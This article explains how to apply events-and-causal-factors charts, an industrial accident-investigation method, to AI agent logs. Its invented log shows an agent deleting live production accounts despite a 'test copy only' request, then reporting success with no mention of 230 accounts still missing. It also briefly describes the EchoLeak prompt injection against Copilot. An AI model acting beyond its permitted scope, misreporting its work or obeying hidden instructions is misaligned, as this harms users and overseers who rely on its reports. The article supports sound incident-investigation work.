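# Events-and-causal-factors charts for AI agent incidents

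## What the chart shows and what an agent log records

An events-and-causal-factors chart (ECF chart) is a left-to-right diagram of an accident that shows the events in order and the conditions that affected them. Investigators mark the events and conditions they judge to have been major contributors. Safety specialists in the United States developed the method in the 1970s for accidents involving people and equipment, such as pipeline ruptures, tractor rollovers and X-ray exposures. The US Department of Energy (DOE) still includes it among the methods it describes to its own investigators.

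An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools such as a command line, a database or a mail program and receive their results. If an agent deletes the wrong database, investigators will usually have a log of that loop, often a very long one, and will need to turn it into an account of what happened and why. The ECF chart was developed for industrial safety before such logs existed, and there appears to be no published case of an investigator using it by name on one. Applying it to agent logs is therefore still a proposal.

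### Where the chart comes from

Sources differ on who invented the chart. *Root Cause Analysis Handbook* (Armstrong, Cecil and Taylor, 1989), a manual for DOE's Savannah River nuclear site whose pages are dated March 1988, credits Ludwig Benner and his colleagues at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A later book also titled *Root Cause Analysis Handbook* (2005) gives the same credit in nearly the same words. *Event and Causal Factors Charts*, a chapter in the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, says only that the basic concept probably came from Benner. It places the charts themselves within W. G. Johnson's work for the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, in the early 1970s.

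The 1978 guide to the method helps reconcile these accounts. J. R. Buys and J. L. Clark wrote it at the System Safety Development Center, which the contractor EG&G Idaho ran for DOE, and Armstrong and colleagues reprint it in full. According to Buys and Clark, Benner's group pioneered the use of sequence diagrams in accident investigation, and the ECF chart grew out of that work. They credit their own description of the technique to Benner and Henry Wakefield of the NTSB and to the center's staff. Publication dates do not settle the method's origin. Johnson published an article on sequences in accident causation in the *Journal of Safety Research* in 1973, and Benner's article on charting several lines of events appeared in the same journal in 1975. Most likely, the sequence diagram came from Benner's group, and Johnson and the center made it part of a larger method of investigation and taught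 it across DOE.

That larger method is the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT). Johnson, who had recently retired as general manager of the National Safety Council, built it around a big logic diagram. The loss is at the top, and the branches below list what can go wrong in the control of the work and in the management behind it. An investigator goes through the branches and checks whether each item was adequate. (The phrase "less than adequate", or LTA, appears in the ovals of many ECF charts.) MORT treats an accident as an unwanted transfer of energy to a person or an object. Buys and Clark therefore advise investigators to use the chart together with the tree and two other MORT tools. Change analysis compares the accident with an occasion when the same work went well. Energy trace and barrier analysis follows the energy and identifies what should have stopped it. The chart adds the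 order of events in time. NERC's *Root-Cause Analysis Tools* (2024), a guide from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for companies that run the power grid, notes that neither change analysis nor barrier analysis can show a sequence of events clearly.

DOE's guidance has gone through several versions since 1978. The contractor Scientech produced one in August 1995. NERC recommends it as easier to follow than DOE's 2012 handbook, and some trainers still use its example chart. In *ECFA+ Events and Conditional Factors Analysis Manual*, Kingston, Jager and colleagues (2007) built a variant on the 1995 text and added a decade of refinements. DOE's handbook, *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012), has two volumes. The first gives a formal procedure for the chart, and the second extends causal-factors charting from accident investigations to operational safety reviews.

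The current standard is DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024), or DOE-STD-1197-2024. DOE expanded the 2011 standard with a section on how to investigate, which describes four methods in detail, including the ECF chart. DOE recommends the chart for many-sided problems and warns that it takes time and some familiarity with the system under investigation. The standard calls the whole mishap an "incident", which leaves "event" free for the single occurrences inside it. That usage is worth keeping because software engineers tend to use "event" for both.

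The 1978 guide builds on Benner's ideas that an accident results from successive events that produce unintentional harm, and that these events happen during a work activity in which people are aiming at some other outcome. This description fits an agent that wipes a live database during a clean-up job well, but it fits badly, at least as an accident, when an attacker has set the agent to wipe the database, because the harm is then intended.

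### The parts of the chart and the rules for drawing it

An *event* is a single dated occurrence. The investigator states it with one subject and one active verb, as in "Mechanic checked front end alignment", and draws it as a rectangle. A *condition* is a state or circumstance that affected an event, such as a pressure of 1000 psig in a tank, and the investigator draws it as an oval. Investigators new to the method tend to find this distinction harder than they expect, but the basic test is whether the statement describes something that happened or a state that existed at the time.

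The *loss event* is the event that did the harm and prompted the investigation. The *primary event line* is the main horizontal sequence of events that lead directly to the loss event and follow directly from it. A *secondary event* affected the primary line but was not directly part of it, and goes on a separate line above or below. A *causal factor* is an event or condition that the investigators judge to be a major contributor to the incident.

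Any of these can be *presumptive*, meaning that investigators assume it without valid evidence because the sequence makes little sense otherwise. A presumptive event or condition has a dashed outline. Armstrong and colleagues allow such boxes but insist that they do not excuse a thin investigation. NERC is stricter, and in its guide it asks investigators to use as few as possible, put a question mark in each, and add a reminder to their evidence table to keep looking for data that would confirm or refute the assumption.

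Arrows join the boxes. In the older guides, bold arrows connect primary events, ordinary solid arrows connect secondary events to each other and to the primary line, and dashed arrows run from conditions. Time goes from left to right. Vertical position has a looser meaning. In the general layout that Buys and Clark suggest, secondary events lie next to the primary line, contributing factors further out, and systemic factors at the outer edges, both above and below. The further a box is from the primary line, the more it concerns the organisation in which the accident took place.

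The primary line may branch, or several lines may merge at one key event. Buys and Clark are relaxed about the rest as well. They tell readers with an unusual case to depart from the guidelines if that makes the chart clearer, and later guides have taken the advice. This is how three of them draw the same things:

| Element | Armstrong and colleagues | DOE, 2024 standard | NERC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
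| Event | Rectangle with date | Rectangle with date and time | Rectangle |
| Condition | Oval, at no fixed level | Oval above the event it affected | Oval |
| Loss event | No special shape | Diamond | Star or explosion shape with a thick border, under the name "terminal event" |
| Causal factor | One common symbol, added to the event or condition | Octagon above the events or conditions it caused | Different colour or shape, or one end of the oval coloured in |
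| Presumptive item | Dashed outline | Dashed outline | Dotted or dashed outline, or a cloud, with a question mark |
| Break in a long line | No symbol | Triangle at both ends of the break | No symbol |

Some of these differences can mislead readers. In DOE's standard, a diamond represents the incident itself, but NERC describes a tradition in which investigators marked a root cause by turning a yellow sticky note 45 degrees to form a diamond. Armstrong and colleagues offer the triangle as one of the symbols for causal factors, but in DOE's standard it only shows where a line continues on another page. DOE accepts any shape that readers understand, so in practice the chart needs a key.

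In the Savannah River handbook, a causal factor is an event or condition already on the chart, with a symbol added to mark it as causal. DOE instead draws the causal factor as a separate octagon above the things it caused. The older usage seems preferable for an agent log because each rectangle can stay tied to the log records behind it, and an investigator who changes their mind about a cause only has to remove a symbol.

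All the guides advise investigators to start a skeleton chart as soon as facts come in and fill its many gaps later. The gaps are useful because a box that does not follow from the one before it suggests a missing step. It is usually easiest to begin at the loss event and work outwards in both directions. Buys and Clark wrote each event on an index card and taped the cards to a wall. Armstrong and colleagues later used sticky notes. NERC offers a spreadsheet template and recommends a long roll of butcher paper as an alternative. For the final report, investigators condense the working chart into a short one that a manager can understand quickly.

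### The dump truck on the hill

Buys and Clark teach the method with an invented accident. The Ajax Construction Company starts building a condominium on a hill above a city on Monday, October 4, 1976. On Friday it shuts the project down for the weekend and leaves several vehicles on the site, including a 2½-ton dump truck. On Saturday a nine-year-old boy who lives four blocks away climbs the hill, finds the truck unlocked, gets into the cab and plays with the controls. He apparently releases the emergency brake, and the truck rolls down the hill, picking up speed. The boy stays inside because he is afraid to jump, and he does not know how to use the brakes. The truck hits a parked car, and he suffers serious cuts and a broken leg. The company's safety program required drivers to lock unattended vehicles and chock the wheels, but nobody had verified that the drivers received these rules.

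Set out by level, with the wording shortened here and there, the chart contains the following:

| Level | Boxes |
| --- | --- |
| Secondary line | Ajax initiated hilltop project (10/4/76) → Ajax shut down project for weekend (10/8/76) → Driver parked truck on hill (10/8/76) |
| Conditions of the truck | Truck not locked; wheels not chocked |
| Conditions in the company | Safety rules established for unattended vehicles; rules not communicated to drivers (presumptive); internal communication LTA (presumptive); management control LTA (presumptive) |
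| Primary event line (10/9/76) | Boy climbed hill → Boy climbed into cab → Boy manipulated vehicle controls → Boy accidentally released brakes (presumptive) → Truck rolled down hill, in parallel with Boy stayed in truck → Truck crashed into parked auto → Boy suffered serious cuts and broken leg |
| Conditions of the boy | Supervision LTA; afraid to jump; did not know how to apply the brakes; could not control truck |

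The primary line covers one Saturday and follows the boy and the truck. The secondary line above it shows how an unlocked truck came to be on a slope. It starts five days earlier, follows the company and a driver, and ends with the truck being parked. That event leads into the two ovals, which show the conditions that let the boy get in and the truck roll. Without the secondary line, the chart would not explain those conditions, and the accident would look like the result of a child's disobedience alone.

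The truck rolled while the boy stayed in it, so the chart shows these two events as parallel rectangles at the same position on the primary line. The example has little other overlap, but parallel rectangles can also show events that overlap for longer.

The release of the brake is the only presumptive event, and it set the truck moving. Armstrong and colleagues suppose that the boy could not remember releasing it or would not admit to it. Investigators could hardly leave the event out, because a parked truck does not start to roll just after someone plays with the controls unless the brake has been released. They draw it in a dashed rectangle to show that they inferred it from what came before and after.

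Buys and Clark left the causal factors unmarked. Armstrong and colleagues added small lightning bolts to mark three, all of them conditions: inadequate supervision of the boy, inadequate management control, and inadequate internal communication. They deliberately left the unlocked door and the unchocked wheels unmarked because, they argue, those conditions describe what happened, and an investigator should care more about why the truck was in that state.

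This advice is sensible, but it has a drawback that the handbook does not discuss. Two of the three causal factors are in dashed ovals, which mark assumptions. The investigation found no verification that the drivers had received the rules, which is weaker than finding that they had not received them, so the chart shifts its emphasis from two well-established facts to two assumptions. The third factor, the boy's supervision, is well enough established, but Ajax could not control it, and Armstrong and colleagues define a root cause as something management has the control to fix. They acknowledge how much judgement is involved in choosing causal factors, and they mark them on the finished chart as a separate last step.

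The same handbook contains a messier chart of a real incident at Savannah River in February 1987, in which operators ran a plutonium process while the impellers in one mixing vessel were not turning. The chart fills three pages and has six causal factors and no secondary events. On the evening shift, an operator tried to start the cycle seven times and got an alarm message at the console each time. The investigators drew the seven attempts as a single rectangle giving their number and the hours. After the shift change, another operator made two more attempts, and a supervisor then entered a false "running" signal at the alarm point. The subject of the next rectangle is the control software, which received the expected signal and allowed the start-up. Neutron monitors later activated, and the cycle shut down automatically.

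So the method has some precedent for dealing with repetition and software. But in that case people made only nine attempts over two shifts, the investigators could interview them afterwards, and the control software followed a fixed program.

### What an agent's log contains

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The *model* takes in text and generates text. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and writes the log. The model can reach files, databases and anything else in the outside world only through the harness.

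Each pass through the cycle begins with the *context*, all the text that the harness gives the model as input at that step. This typically includes standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request and a record of earlier passes. The model then generates a *model output*, which may contain ordinary text, written reasoning or a *tool call*. A tool call is a structured request that the harness carries out, such as a command or a database query. The *observation* is the result as the harness returns it to the model. The harness adds the output and the observation to the context and runs the model again. The cycle normally stops when the model generates an answer with no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

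Here is one pass in four records. The log is invented, and real ones have more fields and less readable contents.

| Record | Time | Source | Kind | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Harness | Context | Standing instructions, a list of tools, and a user's request to find out how much space is left on the reports server |
| 2 | 14:02:13 | Model | Model output: text | A sentence announcing a check of the disk |
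| 3 | 14:02:13 | Model | Model output: tool call | A command that reports disk usage on the reports server |
| 4 | 14:02:14 | Harness | Observation | 500 GB in total, 488 GB in use, 12 GB free |

Records 2 and 3 come from a single model turn, although the harness logged them separately. Record 3 is a request and does not by itself prove that the command ran. Record 4 is the text the harness passed back. It is good evidence of the model's input from then on, but somewhat less direct evidence of the state of the disk, since a tool can return an old or truncated result.

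On the next pass the context contains all of this, including the figure of 12 GB. If the model now answers the user, the run ends after two passes. If the task was to free some space, the model may next output a command that deletes files, and the observation from that command will be in the context for the following output. The model can access the earlier part of the run only through the context. The context is therefore the closest equivalent in an agent incident to what an operator knew at the time, and it is more useful to the investigator, who may be able to read it word for word.

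In the dump truck case at Ajax, the surrounding circumstances were fairly clear, but the decisive act, the release of the brake, was a guess. With an agent, the log will often record the decisive act as a tool call, timed to the second, but omit the circumstances, such as who gave the agent permission to delete files, whether anybody had tested the backups, and why the instructions did not mention the live database. An investigator who charted only the log would get many rectangles for events and very few ovals for conditions.

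ECF charts were designed for accidents involving workers and machines, in which an event such as a truck rolling down a hill happens once. An agent log records a cycle that may repeat hundreds of times, with the same four kinds of entry on every pass and each result feeding into the next output. Some passes repeat a failed command, and others correct or undo what an earlier one did. The investigator has to fit this cycle onto a line that runs only from left to right while still showing which passes mattered.

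## Setting the limits of the incident and assembling the record

An investigator first decides which incident the chart covers and collects the relevant records. In the log below, an invented example, a user asks an agent to delete inactive customer accounts from a test copy of a company's database, but the agent deletes them from the live production database. All times come from the harness's clock on 3 March.

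| Record | Time | Source | Kind | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Harness | Context | Standing instructions, a list of tools, and the user's request to delete accounts inactive for two years, "test copy only" |
| 2 | 09:00:05 | Model | Model output: text | A plan to find the address, connect, count the inactive accounts and delete them |
| 3 | 09:00:05 | Model | Model output: tool call | Read the configuration file |
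| 4 | 09:00:06 | Harness | Observation | A long file that lists 10.0.4.12 as the test address and 10.0.4.20 as the production address |
| 5 | 09:00:20 | Model | Model output: tool call | Connect to 10.0.4.12 |
| 6 | 09:00:50 | Harness | Observation | Timed out after 30 seconds |
| 7 | 09:00:54 | Model | Model output: tool call | Connect to 10.0.4.12 |
| 8 | 09:01:24 | Harness | Observation | Timed out after 30 seconds |
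| 9 | 09:01:28 | Model | Model output: tool call | Connect to 10.0.4.12 |
| 10 | 09:01:58 | Harness | Observation | Timed out after 30 seconds |
| 11 | 09:02:03 | Model | Model output: tool call | Connect to 10.0.4.12 |
| 12 | 09:02:33 | Harness | Observation | Timed out after 30 seconds |
| 13 | 09:02:38 | Model | Model output: tool call | Connect to 10.0.4.12 |
| 14 | 09:03:08 | Harness | Observation | Timed out after 30 seconds |
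| 15 | 09:03:10 | Harness | Compaction | A summary in place of the user's request and records 2–14: "Task: delete accounts inactive for two years. Addresses on file: 10.0.4.12, 10.0.4.20. First address timed out five times." |
| 16 | 09:03:15 | Model | Model output: text | A proposal to try 10.0.4.20 |
| 17 | 09:03:15 | Model | Model output: tool call | Connect to 10.0.4.20 |
| 18 | 09:03:16 | Harness | Observation | Connected |
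| 19 | 09:03:20 | Model | Model output: tool call | Count accounts inactive for two years |
| 20 | 09:03:21 | Harness | Observation | 4,180 accounts |
| 21 | 09:03:26 | Model | Model output: tool call | Delete those accounts |
| 22 | 09:03:29 | Harness | Observation | 4,180 accounts deleted on host accounts-prod |
| 23 | 09:03:34 | Model | Model output: text | A statement that accounts-prod is the production database |
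| 24 | 09:03:41 | Model | Model output: tool call | Restore the deleted accounts from the latest backup |
| 25 | 09:05:02 | Harness | Observation | 3,950 accounts restored |
| 26 | 09:05:09 | Model | Model output: text | A report to the user that the task succeeded, with no mention of the 230 accounts still missing |

Record 15 is a *compaction*, in which the harness replaces earlier context with a summary because the context has grown too long. This summary omits the words "test copy only" and the labels that distinguished the test address from the production address.

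### Where the incident begins and ends

NERC advises investigators to start with a written scope that states what happened, when it happened and which consequences the organisation wants to prevent in future. For the invented case, it might read: "On 3 March at 09:03 an agent deleted 4,180 accounts from the production database, and 230 are still missing." The team also needs a charter that names its members and management sponsor and gives it authority to request documents and interviews. For agent incidents, that authority may have to extend to other companies, because one firm may run the model, another may supply the harness and a third may host the database.

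The loss event is the deletion (records 21–22). The earlier connection to production violated the user's restriction but harmed nothing by itself, and the final report misled the user only after the harm was done. The loss covers all 4,180 accounts, even though the agent restored most of them, because the restored accounts were also missing for about a minute and a half. A team that cared mainly about false reports could reasonably choose record 26 as its loss event, but it would need a different scope statement and would produce a different chart.

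The guides are less definite about where to start. NERC's worked example concerns a fault on a power line early one Saturday. The chart starts at 08:00 on Friday, when a technician began to commission a new circuit breaker. It shows older facts, such as a factory wiring mistake, as conditions. A University of Glasgow textbook chapter on causal analysis applies DOE's methods to two lost NASA spacecraft. Its first chart for one of them, the Mars Climate Orbiter, starts at the launch in December 1998. A later version goes back to the decision to use asymmetric solar panels, because the panels explain why the craft had to correct its momentum so often.

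For an agent incident, the user's request is a sensible provisional starting point. The investigator can go further back whenever a condition on the chart needs explaining. In the invented case, somebody gave the agent credentials that worked on production, and somebody put both addresses in one file. Those decisions were probably made weeks or months before record 1, and neither is in the log.

DOE has two rules for where the chart ends. If people discovered the incident late, the chart *should* include events up to the time they discovered it or its consequences. If the response was poor, the chart *may* also include the response, so that the team can analyse why it was poor. For major incidents, NERC advises expecting questions about the response in every case, and placing the loss event near the middle of the page to leave room on the right.

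Both rules apply to the deletion. The model output in record 23 identifies the production host five seconds after the harness logged the deletion, but no person learned of the loss from it, and the report in record 26 gave the user no reason to check. The chart should therefore continue until a person found out, perhaps through a customer's complaint. That date has to come from outside the log. The chart should also include the restore and the report, because they make up the response, which left 230 accounts missing.

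Investigators should be careful with explanations that arise during the response. The Climate Orbiter chart continues past the last signal to a meeting of navigators and engineers, and then to the discovery of a software fault, all before NASA formed its investigation board. The Glasgow chapter warns that such early diagnoses can narrow the later inquiry. It notes that the board's first report dealt almost exclusively with the faults found at that stage, though it does not accuse the engineers or the board of bias. An agent that reports on its own mistake creates a similar risk. Record 26 is good evidence of what information the user had at 09:05 but weak evidence of the state of the database.

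### The records to collect

The agent's log is only one of the records that a chart needs:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could settle in the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model inputs and outputs | The full context at each step and everything the model generated | Whether the restriction was still in the context at record 16 |
| Tool calls and results | Arguments, results, errors, start and finish times | Which command deleted the accounts |
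| Harness actions | Compactions, time limits, filters, requests for approval | When and how the restriction dropped out |
| Versions and settings | Exact versions of model, harness and tools; sampling settings | Whether a recent update changed the summaries, and how to replay the run |
| Permissions | Credentials, their reach, and who granted them | Why an agent on a test task could delete production accounts |
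| The affected system's own logs | Connections, commands and changes, timed by that system's clock | Which 230 accounts are missing |

Most of this list follows *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which identifies the records investigators need to test each kind of cause. It divides causes into system factors such as training and harness design, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors such as overlooking an input. A developer's change log can help test only system factors, and a user's prompt only contextual ones. Written reasoning, where the model produces it, is relevant to all three kinds, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the model's output.

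An incident report should give the exact versions, the less sensitive settings, a description of each tool, and the log with private details removed. The developer should keep much more in case someone asks for it: complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, a history of changes, how the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after its use.

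Public databases of AI incidents contain almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Prompts and written reasoning are often private or commercially sensitive, and developers have little incentive to share findings that reflect badly on them. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to disclose confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, but without the intermediate prompts and outputs, an outsider cannot determine whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's or recognised them and complied anyway. An ECF chart built from public sources would probably show a well-documented loss event preceded by a long series of dashed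 boxes.

Investigators should request the affected system's own logs separately, because a later correction can hide the original act. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, ran a test in which an agent sometimes updated the wrong customer order. The agent could correct the order afterwards, but every update left a permanent audit record. In the invented case, an administrator who looked at the database on 4 March would find 230 accounts missing and no sign that 3,950 others had briefly disappeared.

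### What monitoring software keeps by default

Many companies will have only the data their monitoring software collected, rather than a log like the one above. Much of that software follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how programs run. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

The standard's rules for generative AI are still unsettled. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*. Boyu Wang writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the move happened in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, the new repository had no official release and still labelled the rules "Development". The details below come from the text before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, so an investigator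 should check which version the company's software follows.

| Subject | Recorded by default, where available | Only if the operator opts in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model call | Operation, provider, model name, settings, token counts, reason for stopping, error type | Standing instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name, description and type, call identifier, error type | Arguments and result |

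A token is a word or piece of a word, so the token count measures how much text went in or came out. Spans can omit the content itself because of privacy, regulation and the cost of storage. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends that operators store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. An investigator who finds spans without content should ask whether it was stored elsewhere.

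A bare trace would be a poor basis for a chart of the deletion. The sample tool span in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* gives the tool's name, type and an identifier, but not its arguments or result. If the agent used one database tool for both the count in record 19 and the deletion in record 21, the two spans would differ only in their times and identifiers. Token counts would be slightly more useful, because a sharp fall in input tokens between two model calls suggests a compaction, but they would not show which words the summary left out. No standard field for a tool call records the credentials it used.

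Error codes do not fill this gap. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks a medical scheduling agent to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then fails to find a new slot. Every tool call can return a success code, because the mistake is in the order of the calls and how they relate to the request. In the invented log, every tool call after record 14 also succeeded.

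### Faults in the record

An investigator can get the order of events wrong even with a full log. Some harnesses write one record for each tool call and timestamp it when the call ends. The restore in records 24–25 took 81 seconds, so such a log would date it to 09:05:02. A customer's login attempt at 09:04:30 would appear to come before the restore began. Before placing events on the chart, investigators should find out whether each timestamp marks the start or the end, and for long operations they should obtain both.

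Clocks on different machines may also disagree. If the production database's clock runs four seconds slow, its audit log will show a deletion made at 09:03:28 as happening at 09:03:24, two seconds before the model issued the command. The usual remedy is to find an event that both machines logged, such as the connection in records 17–18, and use it to calculate the difference between the clocks. In NERC's power-line example, the fault began at 02:47:42.120 and a relay signaled a breaker to open eight milliseconds later, so a ten-millisecond error between recorders could have reversed their recorded order. The breaker opened at 02:47:42.173, and the investigators could check that time against a second recorder at another substation.

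A truncated result may have been cut short at either of two points. If the harness shortened it before passing it to the model, the model's input was incomplete and the truncation belongs on the chart. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the harness does not show it all the error messages. If the monitoring software shortened the result only when storing it, the model had the full text and only the stored record is incomplete. OpenTelemetry's rules allow monitoring software to truncate messages, and also allow an operator's own code to alter the content before storage. The harness's code and settings will usually show where the truncation happened.

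A log that seems complete may still omit the context. Many agents keep only the most recent part of a long conversation in the context, and Wang and colleagues note that this can discard early but important instructions. A transcript of every message in the run therefore doesn't prove what input the model had at a given step. In the invented case, a transcript without record 15 would contain "test copy only" at the top, and a reader would naturally assume that the restriction was still in the context at record 16. The safest log keeps the exact input to every model call. Without one, investigators can try to rebuild the input from the harness's code, but should treat the result as presumptive.

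Companies delete logs on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the first complaint about a missing account arrived five weeks after 3 March, a provider on a 30-day schedule would already have deleted its copy. An agent with broad permissions could also delete logs on its own machine. When an incident is discovered late, the chart must cover a longer period with less evidence, so investigators should first ask every company involved to suspend deletion.

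### What a missing record does to a chart

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars in December 1999 carrying two small probes, is an extreme case of an incident with missing records. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit telemetry (measurements sent by radio) during entry, descent and landing. The antenna turned away from Earth on schedule, the signal stopped as expected, and nobody heard from the lander or the probes again.

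The Glasgow chapter's first chart of the loss contains only what people could observe. A more detailed chart sets out a possible cause, in which sensors in the lander's legs produce a false touchdown signal when the legs unfold about 1,500 metres up. The software stores the signal and shuts down the engines when the radar detects the ground at 40 metres. The investigation board had "little doubt" that a premature shutdown of this kind was the probable cause, but could not rule out others.

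The shutdown does not explain the silence of the probes, which should have separated from the lander much earlier. The detailed chart therefore shows their correct separation as a presumptive event, followed by an electrical failure after impact. If they never separated, a single earlier fault could account for all three losses, and that would need another chart. The chapter concludes that investigators without telemetry have to draw several charts for alternative sequences. NERC, by contrast, holds that a finished chart should show what happened and leave out alternatives. That is a good rule when the evidence supports one sequence, but otherwise a single chart would make the investigators look more certain than they are, and it seems better to print the alternatives.

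Losing record 15 alone would put the investigators of the deletion in a similar position, because they could no longer tell whether the restriction was in the context when the model proposed the second address. They would be left with two possible charts, one where the restriction was missing and the company should change how its harness writes summaries, and another where the model's output violated a restriction that was present, so a better summary would have made no difference. Record 15, which shows which chart is right, is only a few lines long. The Polar Lander's investigators called the choice to fly without telemetry "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one", and a company that turns off content logging to save on storage makes a similar tradeoff.

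### The evidence matrix

To keep track of which evidence supports which box, NERC recommends an evidence matrix, a table with one row for each event or condition on the chart. The key in the first column, E for an event or C for a condition, also goes inside the box. NERC's sample, with the wording shortened, looks like this:

| Key | Text in the box | Date and time | Evidence and comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
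| C01 | Old breaker had failed routine maintenance and was 49 years old | Before E01 | Maintenance history |
| C02 | New breaker is open; neighbouring breaker is closed | Before E01 | Thursday's equipment status record |
| E01 | Technician begins commissioning breaker | Friday, 08:00 | Work order |
| E02 | Technician finds and corrects miswiring | Friday, about 09:00 | Work order |

NERC normally numbers the keys in sequence. With an agent log it may be more convenient to reuse the record numbers, so that a reader can go straight from a box to the log. The rows for records 15 and 22 would then be:

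| Key | Text in the box | Date and time | Evidence and comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E15 | Harness replaced user's request and earlier steps with a summary | 3 March, 09:03:10 | Record 15 has the full summary, and record 1 has the original wording. The summary omits "test copy only" and the address labels. Still needed: the exact model input for record 16, in case the standing instructions repeated the restriction. |
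| E22 | Agent deleted 4,180 accounts from production database | 3 March, between 09:03:26 and 09:03:29 | Record 21 has the command, and record 22 has the result and host name. The count in record 20 agrees. Still needed: the database's audit log, for the exact time, the credentials used and a list of the accounts. |

The matrix is mainly a working tool, and most published reports leave it out. It is most useful when somebody asks how the team knows something, and NERC considers it indispensable for an investigator who has to testify in court. As a reminder, NERC marks presumptive items with a red "BOLO" ("be on the lookout") in the last column. The moment when a person first learned of the missing accounts would start with that mark, because DOE's rule on late discovery requires that moment on the chart but none of the 26 records contains it.

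## Turning log records into events and conditions

The evidence matrix lists the source for each box, but the investigator still has to write the box's text. Record 17 of the deletion log is a command to connect to 10.0.4.20. Charting it as "Agent connected to production" assumes that the connection succeeded, which only record 18 shows. "Production database was accessed" leaves out who accessed it, and "Agent decided to try production" adds a decision that no record contains.

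### Wording an event

Armstrong and colleagues give six criteria for wording primary events, each with a good example and all but the last with a bad one. They accept "Pipe wall ruptured", for instance, and reject "Pipe wall had a crack in it", which describes a condition. Applied to the deletion log, the criteria look like this:

| An event should | Record | Bad wording | Better wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
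| Be an occurrence | 15 | Restriction was missing from context | Harness replaced user's request and records 2–14 with a summary |
| Have one subject and one active verb | 3 | Configuration file was opened and read | Agent requested contents of configuration file |
| Be precise | 17 | Agent tried another database | Agent issued command to connect to 10.0.4.20 |
| Be a single occurrence | 21–22 | Agent issued delete command and database deleted accounts | Two boxes, one for the command and one for the deletion |
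| Include a quantity where possible | 20 | Harness returned a large count | Harness returned a count of 4,180 accounts |
| Follow directly from what precedes it | 17 | The command to connect to 10.0.4.20, placed straight after the fifth timeout | The same command, placed after the summary (record 15) and the proposal (record 16) |

The first criterion also excludes most statements about what an agent failed to do. "Agent failed to check which database it had reached" has no time, because nothing happened. It also implies that the agent had a duty to check, and the investigator would have to show where that duty came from. It is safer to write a condition that anyone with the log can confirm, such as "No command had requested the host's name before record 21."

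Active verbs matter more when charting an agent log than when charting work in a garage, because it is harder to guess who acted. Most readers of "Front end alignment was checked" will correctly guess that a mechanic did it, but "Configuration file was read" could refer to the agent, to the harness loading its settings, or to a person looking at the file afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues omit the subject from some boxes on the dump truck chart, such as "Manipulated vehicle controls", which works because several boxes in a row concern the same boy. In an agent log the subject changes with nearly every record, so it is worth writing out each time.

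When an event comes from a log, its box needs the action and its target, and the full command can go in the evidence matrix. The handbook recommends "Operator turned Valve 32 to 'OPEN' position" over "Operator opened valve", but copying a whole command into the box adds too much detail. A database command can run to several hundred characters, and nobody will read that on a chart.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the sixth criterion, a test for missing steps, with three boxes in a row: a mechanic checks the alignment, finds incorrect camber (the tilt of the wheels), and adjusts it. The test needs some changes for agents, because each model output depends on the whole context and may have little to do with the preceding record. The deletion command in record 21 comes straight after a count of 4,180 accounts, but the count doesn't explain the deletion. The instruction to delete is in the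 summary from record 15. To look for a gap, the investigator should check whether anything in the context at that step could have led to the output, and should draw the arrow from there, even if it passes over several boxes.

### What each kind of record becomes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, a review of how companies can operate and maintain agents, describe a run with a formula that already resembles an ECF chart:

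σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ)

Here σ is the whole run, each *a* is an action, and each *s* is the state of the agent system before or after an action. On a chart, the actions become rectangles and the states become ovals. The chart also needs events that are not the agent's actions, such as a database deleting rows or a person granting access. An investigator can't draw the complete state after every step, so each oval shows one relevant part of the state and the period it lasted.

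The following mapping is a proposal, since neither the ECF guides nor the literature on agents contains one:

| In the log | On the chart | Subject | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model output: text | Event | Agent | The model generated the text at a known time, whether or not the text is true |
| Model output: tool call | Event | Agent | The call is a request and can fail |
| Effect of the call on an outside system | Separate event | The outside system | It has its own time and its own evidence |
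| Return of an observation | Event | Harness | The log shows what text the harness passed to the model |
| Content of an observation | Claim to check; no box until the investigator has checked it | None | A tool can return an old, incomplete or false result |
| Compaction | Event | Harness | The harness changed the model's input at a known time |
| Text present in or absent from the context | Condition with a first and a last step | None | It persists over several outputs |
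| Instructions, permissions, model version | Standing condition | None | They usually apply throughout the run |

The split between a tool call and its effect matters because a log can easily contain a call that had no effect on any outside system. A service may reject the request because the agent has used up its quota, or the harness may hold it until a person approves. The model may also call a tool that does not exist, an error that Wang, Li and colleagues include among planning anomalies.

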